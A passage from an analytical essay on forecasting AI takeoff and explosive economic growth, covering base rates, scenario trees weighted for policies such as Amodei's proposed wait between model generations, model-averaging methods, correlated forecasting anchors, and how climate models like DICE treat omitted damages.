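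A bigger limitation is that the method ignores AI's actual progress. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2%. The chance falls because six more years have passed without AGI, regardless of how much AI improved in those years. Davidson intended his result as a starting point for people to update with such evidence, but his own later work relied on explicit models instead. One of his 2023 simulations gave a 28% chance of full automation by 2030, more than three times the chance this method had given for AGI by 2036.

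### Base rates for growth accelerations

Three months later, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Estimates based on history vary widely depending on how far back the forecaster looks.

| Historical record | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years | Growth stays at about 2% a year |
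| World output since 10,000 BCE, fitted with a smooth curve | Growth above 30%, median year 2043 |
| The same record, anchored to recent growth and with more weight on recent centuries | Growth above 30%, median year 2093 |

World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. The curve behind the 2043 forecast comes from David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. One obvious flaw is that it put growth in 2019 at about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate.

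Davidson built the third forecast to correct this. His model starts from the actual growth rate and uses the history of how growth changed as the economy got bigger. On average, growth rose by about 40% each time world output doubled. Starting from 3.5%, seven doublings would bring growth above 30% and take about 65 years. The model draws these changes at random from history, so its forecast is very uncertain, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson's preferred setting gives the year 1820 about half as much weight as 2000. Giving it about a quarter as much would delay the median by another 36 years.

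Economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 mostly agreed with the first row of the table. Their average estimate was 2.1% a year per person, and all of them were at least 90% confident that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey, as Davidson noted, showed them data only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, which in effect set their reference class.

For his own forecast, Davidson first used a linear pool to estimate the chance that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top remote worker can, would exist by 2080.

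| Source | Weight | Chance by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's model of computing requirements, as Davidson adjusted it | 70% | 50% |
| Surveys of AI experts | 15% | 45% |
| His own semi-informative prior | 15% | 15% |

The pool gives 44%, which he rounded to 45%. Without the base rate, the result would have been 49%, so including it lowered the result by only five points. With equal weights on the three sources, the result would have been 37%.

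Davidson then gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which multiply to 60%. Multiplying this by the 45% and adding a small allowance for explosive growth without advanced AI gives a total chance of about 30% by 2100. He said that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%. Coefficient Giving has since added a general note to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary of this work, warning that some content may be outdated.

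Some evidence is much more relevant to the near future than to the distant one. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014. Five showed no signs, and two showed trends so slow that they pointed to about 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but barely changed it for 2050 to 2100. A forecaster can make this distinction only by using different weights for different dates.

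### Probabilities for nine objections

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assumed that AI able to do most or all human work will arrive this century, and estimated how likely each of nine obstacles is to prevent explosive growth.

| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Shortages of land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% |
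| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | 10–33% |
| Difficulty in making AI do what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Preference for goods and services from humans | 1–10% |
| Whatever kept earlier technologies from raising growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

They used a base rate for the second obstacle. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the beginning of agriculture, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. By their count, one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. A version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth becomes ten times faster again. A single past event is weak evidence, and they chose a lower probability after looking at particular inputs. For example, the world uses only about a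 thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and has built on about 1.5% of its habitable land.

If the nine obstacles were independent, the midpoints of their ranges would give only a 24% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher overall estimate, 33–66%, because they argue that the obstacles are strongly correlated. If large numbers of very capable AIs are good at solving problems in general, they will probably find ways around most bottlenecks, and if they aren't, several bottlenecks could hold at once. If the obstacles overlapped completely, only the most likely one would matter, and the chance of explosive growth would be about 78%. Erdil and Besiroglu don't measure the correlation, so a sceptic who accepts every row of the table could still defend an estimate of 25%.

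Erdil and Besiroglu cite Davidson's 30% as if it also assumed that advanced AI arrives. Davidson's estimate under that assumption was 60%, so the two reports agree more closely than readers might think.

They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. In 2025 Potlogea and Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, made the weaker claim that a forecaster who gives explosive growth this century a probability below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated. They also said that the outside view offers credible arguments on both sides.

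### Disputes over the reference class

The most common objection to base rates is that a new case belongs to many reference classes, and someone who wants a particular answer can usually find one that gives it. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, expect AI to bring enormous economic and military advantages, so they compare regulating it to regulating nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements. A forecaster who compared AI to nuclear power, which regulation has held back in many countries, would expect regulation to be much more effective. Their other precedent is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated it, and Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s. But the ban was meant to keep a technology from foreigners, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a government could slow one down at home.

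In a linear pool, the choice of reference class mostly affects the slow end of the forecast. If the class in the earlier example had a median of five years instead of 20, the chance of a takeoff longer than 20 years would fall from 25% to 4%. The chance of one within a year would rise only from 25% to 28%, because nearly all of that probability comes from the model. The weights therefore matter more than the class to people worried mainly about a very fast takeoff.

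Davidson's report on AGI uses several reference classes, shows what each implies, and gives a wide range. Readers can replace a class they find unconvincing, though the choice is still subjective. A list of successful technologies is also biased because it leaves out those that failed, and Davidson allowed for this in his more conservative estimate. Kahneman's team would have made the same mistake if it had looked only at the courses that other teams had finished. A record of how long technologies took to transform the economy has the same bias, because it omits the ones that never did.

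Another objection is that no past technology, including electricity and computers, did its own research. Those two changed daily life without lifting growth in rich countries much above 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this record is a good guide to most new technologies, including fusion power. They argue that AI able to replace workers is different, because labour is the only major economic input that people can't increase by investing more money.

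This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the outside view as a check on the models. The argument that AI is exceptional comes from the same growth theory that predicts explosive growth. If the theory is wrong about how well AI can replace people, it undermines both the model's prediction and the reason for ignoring the historical record. The less confident forecasters are in the theory, the more weight they should therefore give the record. Davidson made a similar allowance when he assigned a 20% probability to advanced AI not tending to cause explosive growth, mostly because existing theories might not apply to a world with such AI.

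Davidson also argued that history contains a suitable precedent. Until about 1880, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. As evidence, he cited the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, ranking the regions by technology gave the same order as ranking them by initial population. The chance of this happening at random is 1 in 120, but larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could help explain the match.

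The precedent supports the idea that growth can feed on itself, but it doesn't show how fast this would happen with AI. Even the quicker of the two tenfold increases in growth took about five centuries. Human populations took generations to grow, whereas AI companies can copy a program in minutes.

Base rates are most useful for forecasting AI's economic effects. Construction, court cases and cautious customers delayed earlier technologies and will probably delay AI too, even if AI shortens some of the delays. The improvement of software inside an AI company has almost no precedents. A forecaster who gives a reference class half the weight there needs a better reason than that the model's answer seems too fast.

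## Weighting scenarios and combining several models

Base rates can't cover events with no precedent, such as a law limiting how AI companies use AI in their own research, and takeoff models usually leave such events out too. A forecaster can include them with a scenario tree, listing ways events might depart from the model's assumptions, giving each a probability, and working out what the model implies in each case.

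### A tree with three branches

In the following invented example, takeoff runs from AI that can fully automate AI research to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Branch | Probability of the branch | Chance of takeoff within a year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 60% | 40% | 24 points |
| Developers must wait between model generations | 25% | 15% | 3.75 points |
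| Long pause | 15% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 28% |

The calculation is the same as for a linear pool, but the weights are the probabilities of certain events rather than degrees of confidence in a model. Evidence about these probabilities comes from legislatures and company boards, which a modeller may know little about.

The first branch supplies 24 of the 28 points, so most of the forecaster's effort should go into it. Raising its 40% to 50% would add six points to the total, while doubling the second branch's 15% would add fewer than four.

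The branches must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Real policies make this difficult. For example, the AI Futures Project proposes pacing American companies by introducing several measures roughly in order of difficulty, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A pause followed by a milder rule fits neither the second branch nor the third, so it needs its own branch. A forecaster who had already lengthened takeoff to allow for possible government action would also have to remove that allowance.

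### What a reader has to add

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the forecasters thought more informative than trying to estimate the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
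|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

To turn one of these rows into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is before the milestone and how long the delay would be. Suppose a reader of Halstead's row thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays Automated Coder by two years. Without a slowdown, the chance of reaching the milestone by January 2029 is 50%. If there is one, AI reaches the milestone by then only if it would otherwise have done so by January 2027, which has a 10% chance. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

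That calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI progresses, which is doubtful, because rapid progress alarms people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and therefore called for a pause.

In the invented tree, suppose that technology would allow a fast takeoff in 40% of cases, and that the chance of no interference is 45% in those cases and 70% in the others. The overall chance of no interference is still 60%, but the first branch contributes 18 points (40% × 45%) instead of 24. The remaining fast cases move into the other two branches, which the forecaster also has to recalculate. A reader who multiplies a forecast of what is technically feasible by the overall chance of no slowdown will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of an uninterrupted fast takeoff.

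The exact wording of the condition matters too. The November forecasts give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition allows small slowdowns. It isn't obvious whether a mandatory wait of two or three months would count as substantial, so a reader who adds a branch for such a wait has to decide.

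One reader of the August update wanted another group to publish matching policy forecasts. A second reader, who had tracked the chance of a pause loosely and without a detailed model, thought an independent analysis of how AI governance might develop would help the public. Such forecasts would supply the weights for a scenario tree. Governments need the weights less, because they partly decide whether to require a wait. A legislator who wants to know what a law would change should compare the branches and can ignore the 28%.

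### Amodei's waiting period as a branch

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines possible American legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He suggests that when a company develops a significantly more capable model, it should have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable.

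*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such a rule. In the median estimates, a 60–90-day wait starting in January 2027 delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The distributions are wide, and the estimates generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models.

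Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. If it waited this long each time throughout takeoff, Lifland expects the same two milestones to arrive about two and four weeks later. In both cases, the first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of one wait and the second by up to twice that. Companies continue research with older models during each wait, so they lose much less time than if all work stopped.

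These figures show that the 15% in the invented tree is too low for Amodei's rule. Subtracting one delay from the other suggests that the wait would lengthen takeoff by roughly one and a half to three months. Suppose that takeoff times without a wait follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1 and a 40% chance of takeoff within a year. Adding one and a half to three months to every takeoff lowers that chance to 29–35%. Using this range in place of 15% raises the tree's total from 28% to 31–33%. The wait would have to lengthen takeoff by about six and a half months to lower the chance to 15%.

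A policy's effect can differ from what its name suggests. Lifland also modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, while other research continued. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A forecaster who added six weeks in that branch would exaggerate the delay more than tenfold.

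### What happens after a pause

The 0% in the tree's third branch holds only if the pause interrupts a takeoff that has already begun. If the pause comes earlier, a fast takeoff can still follow. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a developer that stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes. Progress might continue at its old rate, so that a twelve-month pause leaves the developer twelve months behind where it would have been, or the developer might catch up completely. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

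Catching up would make progress unusually fast for a while. Suppose half of all long pauses end before takeoff starts, and in those cases the chance of takeoff within a year is 50% because companies have been accumulating chips. The third branch would then have a 25% chance of a fast takeoff instead of none, and would add almost four percentage points to the total.

The same branch can also give different results in different models. One example is a branch in which computing power grows more slowly. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would start doubling every eight. In a model where research labour drives software progress, the same slowdown would reduce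 growth less. The forecaster therefore needs weights for the models as well as for the branches.

### Bayesian averaging and stacking

Statisticians have two standard ways to set such weights from data. Bayesian model averaging updates them by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of a model and a reference class. Stacking looks for the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate. With two models, A and B, it chooses the weight w that maximizes

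Σ log [w × P_A(outcome i) + (1 − w) × P_B(outcome i)]

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose models A and B each forecast many yes-or-no events, such as whether AI will pass a certain test by a certain date. A gives every event a 90% chance, B gives every event a 50% chance, and 70% of the events occur.

| | After 10 events | After 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian weight on B | 67% | 99.9% |
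| Bayesian forecast for the next event | 63% | 50% |
| Stacking weight on B | 50% | 50% |
| Stacking forecast for the next event | 70% | 70% |

Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models is true. For example, models A and B may both be wrong, while an equal mixture of them matches the record. If B fits slightly better than A, Bayesian averaging ends up giving B nearly all the weight, and the forecast gets worse as evidence accumulates. Stacking doesn't need a true model in the set and would find the equal mixture, but it assumes that the future will resemble the record.

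Stacking is also unreliable with few outcomes. If nine of the first ten events had occurred, it would have put all the weight on A, and if only five had occurred, it would have put all the weight on B. With a true rate of 70%, chance alone produces nine or more occurrences, or five or fewer, about 30% of the time.

No AI takeoff has been completed, so forecasters can't yet score takeoff models against one. They could score the models on intermediate results instead, such as the pace of research at leading companies, but the models don't all predict the same things. For instance, GATE predicts economic growth, while Davidson and Houlden's model predicts years of AI progress per year. Modellers also keep changing their models. The AI Futures Project began simulating training runs in August 2026, so its earlier record is a weaker guide to the new version's accuracy.

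Models can also make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about what comes next. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises this problem with the AI Futures Project's model, which treats the step from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as just another research milestone. People who expect slower progress often think that step will need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated doesn't help determine which side is right. If both sides expected the acceleration equally, Bayesian averaging would leave their weights unchanged, and stacking would provide no reason to favor either.

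Assuming that the truth is somewhere in the set can also cause problems within a single model. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. They responded in part by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for AI that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027.

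This filtering is a form of Bayesian updating, and it works well if some of the runs are roughly right. But runs from the edge of a distribution can match an observation for the wrong reason. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. They then looked for mistakes in the model itself but reached no strong conclusions.

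### Three ways to date one milestone

The AI Futures Project sets the weights in its ensemble by judgement. Its model calculates how effective compute grows, but the group must also estimate how much is enough for Automated Coder. It based this estimate on time horizons alone until August 2026, when it added two other methods, which it calls anchors.

In a simple version of the uplift anchor, the gain from AI assistance (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The full model also includes automation speeding up progress. With this anchor, it gives a median of October 2027, a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by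 May 2031, according to figures that a reader quoted from the AI Futures Project's website.

The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For the revenue anchor, the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching Automated Coder, then use this trend to calculate when its models will be capable enough to earn it. They thought growth would soon slow, so they assumed revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

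The time-horizon anchor depends on a guess about how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his median guess from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the time horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

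The forecasters give uplift the most weight (49.9% for Kokotajlo, according to the same reader) and divide the rest between revenue and time horizon. The uplift expected at Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the revenue or time horizon, and the AI Futures Project expects uplift's growth to stay closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

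Readers were especially doubtful about revenue. One pointed out that much of it came from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so it could keep rising even if AI didn't improve. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down while AI kept improving.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three anchors gave similar dates. He stressed that he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied.

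### How much agreement is worth

A linear pool of three identical distributions is that same distribution, however they were made, so their agreement adds no confidence. Kokotajlo's extra confidence therefore had to come from treating the anchors as three measurements of one date, whose errors partly cancel when he averages them.

How far they cancel depends on how strongly they are correlated. If n estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of their average is

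σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

Suppose there are three methods and each has a standard deviation of 12 months. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods | Chance that two of them agree within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | 3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9.8 months | 1.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 11.2 months | 1.2 | 21% |
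| 0.95 | 11.8 months | 1.0 | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.8, using three methods instead of one reduces the standard deviation by only about 7%. Adding more methods of the same kind helps very little, because the standard deviation cannot fall below 10.7 months.

Strongly correlated methods would also agree closely. When methods agree within a month or two, that is better evidence that they share errors than that they are all correct, unless each method is much more accurate than its own range implies.

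The correlation is probably high. All three anchors use the same projections of effective compute, so if compute grows more slowly than expected, all three dates are too early. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters' inputs aren't independent of one another either. Kokotajlo took the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt into account when he estimated how fast uplift was growing, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs.

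With the same three methods available, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave medians more than two years apart. Some of that gap comes from adjustments they made after running the model, but it suggests that who makes the forecast matters more than which method they use. Having an outsider set the inputs for one method without seeing the others would be a better test than adding a fourth method from the same forecasters.

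Kokotajlo saw further convergence in his comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But the group tracks the scenario partly by uplift, so this method overlaps with the uplift anchor.

Three months later, there was evidence of a 1.7-fold speed-up, which was unexpected under the model whichever anchor set the date. The group then used a new set of methods to forecast when AI could replace a company's human researchers.

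| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Filtered runs of the full model | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress feeds on itself | 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

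Most of these dates fall in 2027, but several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of the company. If Anthropic is unusual or the assessment is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

A less accurate method can be worth including if its errors differ from those of the other methods. Suppose the errors from uplift and time horizon each have a standard deviation of 12 months and a correlation of 0.8, while those from revenue have a standard deviation of 18 months and no correlation with either. Minimizing the error of the weighted average gives revenue a weight of 18% if we ignore the correlation and 29% if we account for it. The readers' objections to revenue are therefore only one consideration, since a measure that financing deals can distort may still be useful alongside two that unrepresentative coding tests can distort.

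### Scenarios published without weights

Scenario trees need probabilities, but published scenarios often lack them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two endings, one where the leading American company keeps racing and one where it slows down. The year in the title was their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host recalled that the AI 2027 team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland said they included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write a version in which a longer slowdown gave people enough time to make AI safe, but could not make the politics realistic. That difficulty is some evidence that such a slowdown is unlikely, but a forecaster who considered only the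 two published endings would give it no probability.

Lifland also pointed out that a single storyline can leave out events that will probably happen. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. A model run at its most likely settings, with no interruptions, leaves out such events too. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written. Lifland put the chance that AIs would have the specific goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. A forecaster should therefore weight the broad type of future that the scenario represents.

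Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The paths differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupations.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
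| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Ease of finding work in another type of occupation (0.17 is normal) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. This is still much slower than the fastest takeoffs in other models. The paper leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so its model can't produce an explosion driven by research.

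Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios are not predictions and that they "attach no probabilities to them". They surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs, and the median answers led to a result close to the substantial scenario. The answers reflect public expectations, which the paper reports varied widely, so they don't make the substantial scenario the most probable one.

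Readers can supply their own weights, but the result depends heavily on the extreme scenario, which is the least familiar. With 50% on modest, 35% on substantial and 15% on extreme, output in 2030 averages 8.5% higher than without AI, and the extreme scenario accounts for more than half of that gain. Moving ten percentage points of weight from modest to extreme raises the average gain to 11.5%.

The scenarios also pair faster AI with greater difficulty in changing jobs. None of the three combines very capable AI with an easy adjustment for workers, although users can set up that combination in the paper's online tool. Pairing each of three speeds of AI progress with each of three levels of labour-market friction would take nine branches, and the forecaster would have to decide how likely high friction is at each speed.

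## How climate economics handles processes its models omit

Economists were correcting climate models for omitted processes long before anyone modelled an AI takeoff. They estimate the harm from warming with integrated assessment models, the family to which GATE belongs. One of the most widely used is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of the world's output:

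share of output lost = ψ × T²

T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. In the 2023 version, ψ is about 0.0035, so 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1%. The main result is the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use it when they set climate rules.

Economists choose ψ to match published studies of climate damage. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) reports that these studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. These are clearly costly, but economists cannot reliably price them, and a model that omits them sets their cost at zero.

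### A flat allowance

In the 2013 version of his DICE model, Nordhaus added up the damages that studies had priced and raised the total by 25% to cover those they had not. He chose the 25% by judgement rather than estimating it. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) reports that he later found several numerical errors in the survey of studies behind the total. For the 2016 version, he and a colleague collected the studies again, kept the 25% increase, and arrived at damages of 2.1% of world income at 3 °C of warming.

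When the allowance for unpriced damages is a percentage of priced damages, errors in the priced damages carry over to it. If a survey overstates priced damages by a fifth, the allowance is also a fifth too large, even though the mistake had nothing to do with unpriced damages. The 2023 version avoids this by adding a fixed number of percentage points instead.

| Component | Output lost at 3 °C |
|---|---|
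| Published damage studies | 1.6% |
| Tipping points | 1.0% |
| Judgemental allowance for other omissions | 0.5% |
| Total | 3.1% |

The old rule would have given an allowance of 0.4%. In a working paper of the same name, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), Barrage and Nordhaus justified the higher figure by citing impacts nobody can yet quantify reliably, general uncertainty, and recent research missing from their synthesis. They describe the new damage coefficient as almost twice the 2016 one, but judging by the published totals, it is only about one and a half times as large.

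Critics have mostly attacked the damages that DICE includes. In *Few and not so far between* (2017), Howard and Sterner removed duplicates from the published damage estimates and reanalysed them. They found that the duplicates, along with missing variables, had made damages appear to rise too slowly with temperature. Replacing the 2013 damage function with theirs made the social cost of carbon three to four times as high. The *En-ROADS Technical Reference*, which documents Climate Interactive's climate simulator, also describes Nordhaus's estimates up to 2016 as unrealistically low.

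Barrage and Nordhaus tested a middle value from Howard and Sterner's work, a loss of 9% at 3 °C. This raised the social cost of carbon in 2020 to $124 a ton, compared with $50 under the best policy with DICE's own damages. The judgemental allowance makes up a sixth of DICE's damages, so dropping it would lower the cost by roughly a sixth. The discount rate, which sets how much less the model values future consumption, has a far larger effect. Cutting it from 3% to 2% doubles the cost, from $87 to $176.

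Howard and Sterner nevertheless used Nordhaus's 25% in their own damage curve, and a guess that critics adopt can start to look like an established finding.

The closest counterpart in takeoff forecasting is Davidson's adjustment, which also adds a percentage, lengthening the simulated takeoff by 30%. This adds about ten months to the median takeoff of 2.9 years in his main simulation, but only six months to the median of 1.7 years in his simulation with lower training requirements. It isn't obvious why companies would need less time to adopt AI that took less computation to train. A forecaster who expects a delay of a certain number of months should add that number instead of a percentage.

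### A module for each omitted process

The 1% for tipping points in DICE comes from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021). A tipping point is a threshold at which a small disturbance switches a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, into a different state. Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points. Many modeled them crudely, for example by cutting world output by an arbitrary amount, but 21 had at least a simplified basis in geophysics.

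They took modules for eight tipping points from this literature and rebuilt them inside a single model. Some modules simulate a gradual process, such as permafrost thawing and releasing carbon as temperatures rise. Others simulate an abrupt event whose probability in each period increases with warming. They then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters, switching the modules on separately and together.

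| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Less ice and snow left to melt | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

Adding tipping points raises the social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 a ton, although two of them lower it. A slower Atlantic circulation spares some countries damaging warming, and the extra warming caused by losing reflective ice and snow weakens as less remains to melt. A flat allowance for extra damage would miss these offsetting effects, just as a general discount for frictions would miss processes that speed up AI takeoff.

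The 24.5% is close to Nordhaus's old 25% only by coincidence. His figure was meant to cover all unpriced damage, while this one covers eight tipping points and measures a different quantity. The newer estimate is also very uncertain. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their assumptions, the average increase was 42.8%, with a 95% interval from −0.3% to 186%, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of runs.

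The eight separate effects also add up to 24.5%, because interactions that raise the cost happen to offset those that lower it. The combined effect of takeoff frictions can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Two frictions that each cut the growth rate by 30% would each lengthen a takeoff by 43% on their own, but together they would lengthen it by 104%, more than the 86% sum. Two safety checks that take two weeks each add two weeks rather than four if they run at the same time.

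Reducing a module to one number can lose information, as DICE's treatment of tipping points shows. In Dietz and colleagues' model, tipping points lower consumption by about 1% at 3 °C and about 1.4% at 6 °C. DICE adopts the first figure and assumes that the loss grows with the square of temperature, which gives 4% at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their damage function above 4 °C, so the discrepancy matters little for their main results. A takeoff forecaster who took a friction's size from one model and guessed how it grows could make a more serious mistake, because the speeds of most interest are ones nobody has observed.

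The economist Steve Keen and colleagues argued in a 2022 letter that the estimates could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz and colleagues agreed that their figures were probably too low, as they had written in the original paper. But they thought Keen's group had mistaken the extra damage from tipping points for the total damage from climate change. They also objected that much of the letter concerned ecosystems, health and other impacts without a market price, which most of the original analysis left out.

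The reply deals with the misreading, but 1.4% at 6 °C is still not a convincing estimate of the extra damage. Amazon dieback adds just 0.1% to the social cost of carbon because the module counts only the carbon released, not lost species or rainfall. A module that covers a small part of a process can make the whole process look unimportant. For the same reason, a small effect from one of GATE's optional modules is weak evidence about the size of frictions that the module represents only in part.

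GATE's modules and the AI Futures Project's simulation of training runs are the takeoff equivalents, but they belong to different models with different starting points and assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's model has a version with retraining, while GATE includes the cost of expanding compute, so neither shows the combined effect of the two frictions. A takeoff version of Dietz and colleagues' work would rebuild each group's frictions in one model, keep the original parameters, and run the frictions separately and together.

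### Treating a 90% range as a 66% range

Economists take their temperature projections from climate models, which simulate the physics and have omissions of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, based its Fifth Assessment Report partly on about 40 such models. In the scenario with the highest greenhouse gas concentrations, the models gave average warming of 3.7 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. If the results are normally distributed, 90% of them should fall between 2.6 and 4.8 °C.

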